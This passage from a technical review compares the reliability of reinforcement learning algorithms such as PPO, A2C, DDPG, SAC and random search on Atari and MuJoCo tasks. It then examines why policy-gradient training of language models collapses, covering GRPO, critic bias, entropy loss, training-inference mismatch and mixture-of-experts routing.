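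A2C barely scored on Enduro, Freeway, Kangaroo (45 against PPO's 9,929) and Zaxxon (16 against 5,009). ACER, which reuses old experience, failed on the same four games, so switching from A2C to ACER would not have helped on them.

The main evidence that advantage actor-critic is robust comes from A3C, its asynchronous version. Mnih and colleagues trained it on five Atari games with 50 learning rates and random initialisations. On each game, a wide range of learning rates gave good scores, with almost no scores of zero in that range. They concluded that the method is "quite robust" and does not collapse once it is learning. But all five games were among the six they had used for tuning, and none was among the four on which A2C later failed. *Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2018) describes similar sweeps for PPO and A2C on five MuJoCo tasks, where adaptive optimisers, the family that includes Adam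 and RMSprop, were brittle at high learning rates.

### DDPG and stored experience

PPO and A2C are on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy or a very recent version of it collected. Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a large store, the replay buffer, and train on random samples from it. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy method for continuous actions. Its actor outputs a single action μ(s) instead of a distribution, and the program adds random noise to make the agent explore. The critic learns the action value Q(s,a) from the target

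r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

The action a can come from any past policy, because only the next action has to come from the current actor. Training then adjusts the actor's weights to increase Q(s, μ(s)).

The critic's one-step target for a state s includes its own prediction for the next state, s′. If the prediction for s′ is 10 too high and γ is 0.99, the target for s is 9.9 too high, and the error can spread to earlier states. The actor makes this worse by choosing more often the actions that the critic overrates.

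Henderson and colleagues compared DDPG with TRPO and PPO, using five seeds each. The table shows average returns with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
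| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

No method is best on every task. One published explanation for DDPG's results is that they depend on how stable the simulated body is. HalfCheetah is stable, but on Hopper exploration noise can make the agent fall, which ends the episode and makes action values hard to learn. DDPG learned only to survive until the time limit there, which earns about 1,000 points.

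DDPG's lead over PPO on HalfCheetah is also less certain than its deficit on Hopper, where its interval lies entirely below PPO's. In the same study's comparison of codebases, three DDPG implementations averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah, while PPO averaged 2,201, so testing only the weakest implementation would have made PPO look better. On Hopper, all three did worse than PPO.

### Random search with a linear policy

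Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used neither a neural network nor a critic. Their policy multiplies the observation by a matrix M to get the action. In each round, the program draws N random matrices δ, tries M + νδ and M − νδ for each, and updates

M ← M + (α / Nσ) × (sum over δ of [R(M + νδ) − R(M − νδ)] δ)

Here R is the return of an episode, σ the standard deviation of these returns, ν the size of the perturbation and α the step size. The final version also rescales the observations and uses only the most successful directions. These are the best average returns within a million steps:

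| Task | Random search | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | about 110 | about 30 |
| Hopper | 3,047 | about 2,300 | about 900 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 | about 1,900 | about 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 894 | about 3,500 | about 900 |

The comparison favours random search in several ways. Mania and colleagues read the scores for PPO and A2C off published graphs, and they tuned their own method on the same three seeds that they report. During training they also removed the bonus that some tasks give at every step until the agent falls, because agents trained with it learned to stand still. When they ran 100 new seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d, so its success also depends on the seed.

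Swimmer shows how such results can help locate a failure. According to Henderson and colleagues, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming, and PPO scored no higher than that. Random search reached 325 after 100 episodes. In earlier results that Mania and colleagues cite, the natural policy gradient with a linear policy also reached 325, after 1,450 episodes, but TRPO with a neural network never did. Policy gradients can therefore learn Swimmer, and the network or its settings are the more likely obstacle. This evidence is indirect because the programs also differed in other ways.

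Random search takes little enough compute to use as a check on any task with a modest number of observations. If it succeeds, the reward is reachable and the problem lies with the PPO agent. A failure is much less informative, since the task may need a nonlinear policy.

### Failed seeds in other actor-critic methods

A new algorithm may also be unreliable. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an image-based DDPG-type agent with 40 seeds on each of five DeepMind Control Suite tasks. On the walker task, most runs did well, but a few failed early and never recovered, and these runs caused most of the variance.

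When two runs shared only their initial weights and first experience, their scores were almost uncorrelated, so unlucky starting weights did not explain the failures. The researchers traced the failures to the hyperbolic tangent that keeps each action between −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.07 at 2 and 0.0002 at 5. Once the network's outputs are large, almost no gradient reaches the actor, so it keeps choosing extreme actions.

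Rescaling the last hidden layer's output to length 1, in both actor and critic, cut the standard deviation on the walker task from 350 to 7 and raised the mean from 769 to 962. Combining this with several other changes cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks to less than a third. Tanaka and Mahmood found that the same rescaling helped PPO, so someone whose PPO runs fail on some seeds can try it before changing the algorithm.

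An algorithm can also have the best typical score without being the most reliable. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for variation within a run, between runs and between episodes of the finished agent. The measure of risk between runs is the average of the worst results, for example the worst three of 30. The measure of collapse within a run is the drawdown, the current return minus the highest so far. If an agent's return peaks at 4,000 and falls to 800, its drawdown is −3,200.

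Chan and colleagues applied these measures to PPO, DDPG, REINFORCE (an early policy-gradient method), TD3 and SAC on MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs each. TD3 is a version of DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' predictions to counter overestimates. SAC (soft actor-critic) usually does the same, but its policy is stochastic and gets a bonus for entropy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, and SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. Once trained, however, agents from both were relatively inconsistent from one episode to the next. Every algorithm had been tuned for its final score on each task, so other settings might have been more reliable.

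### PPO against off-policy methods in fast simulators

Most of these comparisons ran only a few copies of the environment. In simulators that run thousands, new data are quick to collect, so it matters less that PPO discards data after using them. *QTOP* (2026) describes PPO as the most common choice in these simulators and says that off-policy methods struggle to scale without changes. But several studies since late 2025 have made off-policy methods work there.

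*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a modified SAC on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. The modified SAC performed about as well as PPO on simpler robots, such as grippers and four-legged walkers, and much better on humanoids and many-jointed hands. For every 1,024 new transitions, it takes two gradient steps on 2,048 transitions each, so it uses each transition about four times on average, compared with ten times in PPO's usual settings for simulated robots. But it keeps up to ten million transitions, so each batch mixes data from many past policies.

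FlashSAC also has a six-layer network, several kinds of normalisation and its own exploration method. Some of these might help PPO too, since better networks have already improved it on similar tasks. FlashSAC's lead is a good reason to try it on a humanoid, but it does not show how much of the gain came from stored experience. Comparisons of PPO and TRPO also mixed the effect of the algorithm with that of implementation details, until Engstrom and colleagues gave both algorithms the same ones.

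Other results also favour off-policy methods on humanoids. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) replaces PPO with fast versions of SAC and TD3 because they reuse simulated data. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained with TD3 or SAC covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while those trained with PPO covered about 60. Training took around 12 hours with the off-policy methods and up to 36–48 with PPO. The sprinting study used a fast version of TD3 by default, so the researchers may have designed the task around it.

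Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked in the other direction and kept the reward functions that others had designed for PPO. They trained seven legged robots on rough ground, with 8,192 parallel environments, and SAC matched PPO on all of them with a single set of hyperparameters. They attribute SAC's earlier failures to three causes:

- The declared range of actions was often far too wide or too narrow. SAC spreads its first actions over the whole range, so an overly wide range made the robots move erratically from the start.
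- At a time limit, the simulator returned the first state of the next episode instead of the last state of the old one. PPO can get by with an approximate correction because it soon discards the data, but SAC needs the true last state each time it reuses the transition.
- Rewards took too long to affect the values of earlier states, so the researchers used targets that cover several steps.

The first two faults are in the connection between the algorithm and the environment, so an experimenter who only replaced PPO with SAC would have wrongly concluded that SAC could not learn to walk.

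PPO may also have less information to learn from. *FlashRFCL* (2026) trained agents on tasks with rare rewards, using one demonstration per task. PPO failed completely, while fast versions of SAC and TD3 learned. PPO cannot train on data from another policy, so it could use the demonstration only to choose where episodes started. Off-policy methods therefore have an advantage when demonstrations exist, though starting episodes from easier points did help PPO on BabyAI, where Srinivasan and colleagues had 1,000 demonstrations per level.

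PPO still does better than SAC on some tasks. *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026) reports that PPO beat SAC at deciding when to clean solar panels, even though SAC had been tuned with an automatic search. SAC's reward sometimes dropped sharply during training. But the study compared the highest reward each algorithm reached in training, which can favor an algorithm that had one lucky peak.

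Training speed can also matter more than the final score. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports that SAC scored 0.90 over a whole benchmark and the paper's own on-policy method scored 0.75, but the on-policy method trained 13 to 48 times faster. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises choosing an algorithm according to whether fresh data or computing time is scarcer. Fresh data are scarce on a physical robot, which favours SAC or TD3.

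### When switching is a fair test

If PPO fails on a task and SAC succeeds, the result shows that SAC is the better choice only if both were given a similar chance to succeed.

1. **The same task.** Both algorithms need the same rewards, observations, time limits and reachable actions. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a comparison on a two-armed space robot, verified this with a hash, a short code computed from the configuration that changes if any setting does. The same wrapper code is not enough, as the legged robots showed. Each algorithm also needs sensible action bounds and the true last state at a time limit.
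2. **The same tuning budget.** The space-robot study gave each algorithm four million steps and five seeds but tuned both by hand, which its authors list as a limitation. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) comes closer, with 50 search trials per algorithm on each task. On a chemical reactor, however, each PPO trial lasted a million steps and each SAC trial 100,000. It is better to fix the total amount of the scarcer resource. If a PPO run takes 2 hours and a SAC run 12, then 240 hours pay for 120 PPO trials or 20 SAC trials.
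3. **The same number of new seeds.** The final runs need seeds not used in tuning and a success criterion set in advance. With five seeds each, a difference in success rates is significant at the 5% level only if one algorithm succeeds at least four times more often than the other, such as 5 against 1. With ten seeds each, 10 against 5 is enough.

People often tune PPO for weeks before they consider replacing it. If SAC then succeeds with its default settings, they can switch without tuning it further. If it fails, SAC needs its own hyperparameter search before anyone rules it out, because comparing untuned SAC with tuned PPO is unfair.

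## Training language models with the same methods

Laboratories also use policy gradients to train language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Unlike the agents in games and robotics, these models are already competent when reinforcement learning begins, but many training runs have still collapsed.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The reward usually comes at the end of the answer. In mathematics, a checking program might give +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Where no such check exists, a reward model, a network trained to score answers, can give the reward. One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

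A fixed set of prompts with a fixed checker serves as the fixed environment. Each prompt is like one level of a game, and the model may train on it many times.

### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common variant of PPO without a critic. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

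Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, just as an agent learns nothing from a level it always or never solves.

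GRPO clips each token's probability ratio as PPO does, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it cannot single out the step where the answer went wrong. A good critic could identify that step, but is hard to obtain for long answers.

### A critic that starts out biased

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, which requires long reasoning before the final answer. With ordinary PPO, the answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. The researchers found two faults in the critic.

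The critic's first problem came from its starting weights, which people often copy from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as an answer gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better than average. Each rise is treated as a better-than-expected result and adds to the advantages of earlier tokens. The earliest tokens got the largest errors, which pushed the model towards short answers. In small tasks, a critic that underestimates returns likewise makes almost any action look good.

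The second fault was the default λ of 0.95. Without discounting, only about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) of the final reward reaches the critic's target 100 tokens earlier, and almost none reaches it 1,000 tokens earlier. The default came from MuJoCo and Atari, where rewards often arrive throughout an episode.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone, on answers from the unchanged starting policy. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the actor. The table shows accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

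| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, same λ for both networks | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, separate λ | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

These figures don't include a measure of spread between seeds, so the lead over GRPO is much less certain than the failure of ordinary PPO. A later recipe, *VAPO* (2025), adopted both changes. Alibaba's Qwen team chose not to use critics. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise a general way of obtaining reliable critics.

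### Early loss of entropy

Language models can commit too early, as policies do in small tasks. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Less than 7% of the gain came in the last two thirds of training.

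They found that a simple curve fits the relation between validation performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 42% at an entropy of 0.6 and 50% at zero. If the relation holds, accuracy cannot exceed 50%, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

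To a first approximation, an update that changes each token's logit by Δθ changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δθ)

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the rare token's logit by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. Rewarded answers consist mostly of tokens that already had high probability, so entropy falls.

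Clipping adds to the problem because it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, samples stop raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but a token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit on the probability ratio lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it. To keep entropy from falling, DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28.

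Cui and colleagues instead restrained the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. One method, Clip-Cov, removes the gradient from some of them. The other, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, gives these results for a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
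| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

Preserving entropy can thus help, but entropy is a poor guide to how well a run is going. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the run with larger batches performed much better on new problems. Cui and colleagues also say their curve may not be universal.

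### Two programs that disagree about the policy

A game-playing agent normally uses the same code to choose actions and to compute gradients. Training a large language model usually involves one program built for fast generation, which produces the answers, and another that computes gradients. Both programs load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The data are therefore slightly off-policy even before the first update.

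If μ is the policy in the generating program and π the policy in the training program, Zheng and colleagues write the full probability ratio as

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

The first factor is the mismatch between the programs, and the second is the ratio that PPO normally clips. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that ordinary clipping cannot correct the mismatch. The usual check of the ratios in the first minibatch does not reveal it either, because π_new and π_old both come from the training program. Finding the mismatch requires comparing the two programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens.

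The errors add up over long answers. Suppose the programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on each of 8,000 tokens. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the probability of the whole answer is typically off by about 9%. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of almost 3,000.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which a good algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy. They had a small model answer each problem in a mathematics data set 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. They then trained the model on these problems with two libraries, VeRL and Oat.

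| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO, mismatch corrected for each token | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO, mismatch corrected for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with the full ratio | FP16 | 99% | stable |

BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits. BF16 covers a wider range but is less precise. The smallest number above 1 that it can represent is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The algorithms then performed almost equally well, so much of the difference between them in BF16 had come from how rounding errors affected each one. In another experiment, BF16 training became stable when the generating program used 32-bit numbers,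 but generation took nearly three times as long.

Rounding alone may not explain the collapse. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, even though the number format stayed the same. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore argues that the mismatch is an optimisation problem that develops during training, and proposes adjusting the learning rate. Qi and colleagues also suspect that optimisation drives the growth, but have not confirmed it. The two explanations are compatible, since rounding could create the mismatch and updates could enlarge it.

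Training may collapse mainly because of a few tokens. The model report *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and about 0.01 in the training program, while the average difference for other tokens was around 0.001. Some remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps. The developers then strictly filtered out data with such large differences.

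Other remedies include computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which MiniMax reported in 2025, and making the two programs agree bit for bit, which *FP8-RL* (2026) lists among the engineering approaches. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another weakness of corrections for each token, which adjust the probability of the next token but not how often the model reaches the text before it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) instead replaces GRPO's objective with one designed for off-policy data.

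### When a rounding error changes the network

A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many subnetworks, called experts. In each of these layers, a router picks a few experts for each token. If two experts score almost the same, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the training and inference programs on about 20 million tokens from a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a smaller model without experts. In one set of training runs, GRPO crashed at step 120.

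The researchers, at Peking University and Xiaomi, recorded which experts the generating program used and made the training program use the same ones. This method, called routing replay, halved the divergence to 0.00075, slowed training by only about 3%, and prevented collapse in their experiments.

The Qwen team tested replay in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. With one gradient step per batch, a basic policy gradient with a correction for the mismatch was the most stable method. With several steps per batch, which the team used to speed up learning, stable training required both clipping and replay. PPO similarly uses clipping so that it can take several steps on each batch, where A2C takes only one.

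A drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts that the current router might not choose. *PR2* (2026) notes that this can keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active later. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested freezing the router and two forms of replay, then proposed a method that accounts for how far the routing has shifted.

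### Agents that act over several turns

When a language model acts in an environment, its later observations depend on its earlier actions, as in a game. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with PPO and GRPO on four such tasks. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options with random payoffs. In Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets, in Frozen Lake it crosses a slippery grid, and in WebShop it looks for products in a simulated online shop.

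On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both improved at first and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later and reached higher scores, probably because its critic gave steadier estimates. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable, perhaps because the random slips made values hard to predict. Both algorithms succeeded on WebShop.

The models' reasoning on Bandit was varied at first but later shrank to a few fixed phrases, which Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often fell before performance did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradients also spiked. Training was unlikely to recover after such spikes.

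Once all attempts earn about the same reward, the advantages contain little information. The researchers therefore kept only the starting situations with the most varied rewards. For PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the data extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse during the run. These runs lasted at most 200 rounds, so a later collapse remains possible.

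Entropy can miss this kind of failure. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe models whose reasoning still looked varied but no longer depended on the task. To detect this, they checked which prompt in a batch made each piece of reasoning most likely. In a batch of 64, reasoning that doesn't depend on its prompt matches the right one only 1.6% of the time, by chance. A related measure correlated with final performance at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

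The failure resembles the collapse on Atari, where features had degraded, but *RAGEN-2* explains it differently. When rewards for a prompt barely vary, the task gradient shrinks, while the gradients from the KL penalty and entropy bonus remain equally strong across prompts. Measured gradients fit this explanation, and dropping prompts with little variation in reward improved performance.

### How predictable large runs have become

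Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or working there at the time, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a method whose results they could predict. They modelled the success rate R on held-out problems as a function of computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

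The ScaleRL recipe combines existing remedies. It computes the last layer with 32-bit numbers, drops prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, and stops retrying prompts that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. It replaces GRPO's clipping with CISPO, a method from MiniMax that multiplies each token's gradient by its probability ratio, capped at a maximum. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 worked equally well, whereas changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO changed the performance at which training leveled off.

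Larger batches raised the estimated ceiling but slowed early progress:

| Answers per batch | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |

The error margin for the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, is 0.02, so the ceilings in the first two rows are indistinguishable, but the third is clearly higher. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 GPU-hours a run with 768 answers per batch has made 79% of its total gain, and one with 2,048 has made only 21%. As in the physics tasks, comparing short runs would lead to the wrong choice of setting for a long run. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether noisy updates were the cause here.

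Other recipes were less stable. A GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. With 768 answers per batch, training typically broke down once 10–15% of answers were cut off. With ScaleRL, that share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. The share of cut-off answers is easy to log, and the usual warning signs in robot training include nothing closely comparable.

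Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing them from the finished recipe made little difference on the same model, though they still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Several remedies may thus protect against the same failure, and the value of each depends on which others are already in use.

The evidence on GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, is mixed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, training crashed with GRPO but not with GSPO. But Khatri and colleagues saw several GSPO runs diverge suddenly. The smaller models recovered when restarted from a checkpoint, but the larger one did not.

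### Does a pretrained start make training reliable?

A pretrained model can often earn rewards from the first batch. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 97% chance of containing at least one success. PPO agents that start from random weights may never reach the goal, as on the harder BabyAI levels. Wang and colleagues say the success on WebShop was likely due to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial rewards. The Qwen team found that once training was stable, models first trained on different example solutions ended up performing similarly.

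This advantage is limited to tasks the model can solve reasonably often. At a success rate of 0.1%, 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO.

Starting from a capable model also does not prevent collapse. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the model could already solve every problem some of the time, and GRPO still collapsed. The models that failed on Bandit and Sokoban were pretrained too. Yuan and colleagues found that a strong starting policy makes an accurate critic more important, because a few bad updates can destroy reasoning the model has already learned, which an agent with random weights does not have.

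The successful large runs suggest that a carefully chosen recipe can train predictably, but they do not show how often it fails. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times and trained seven variants that each changed one choice, and all ten runs followed their predicted curves. Even if all ten count as the same method, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, that is about 944,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the whole study used.
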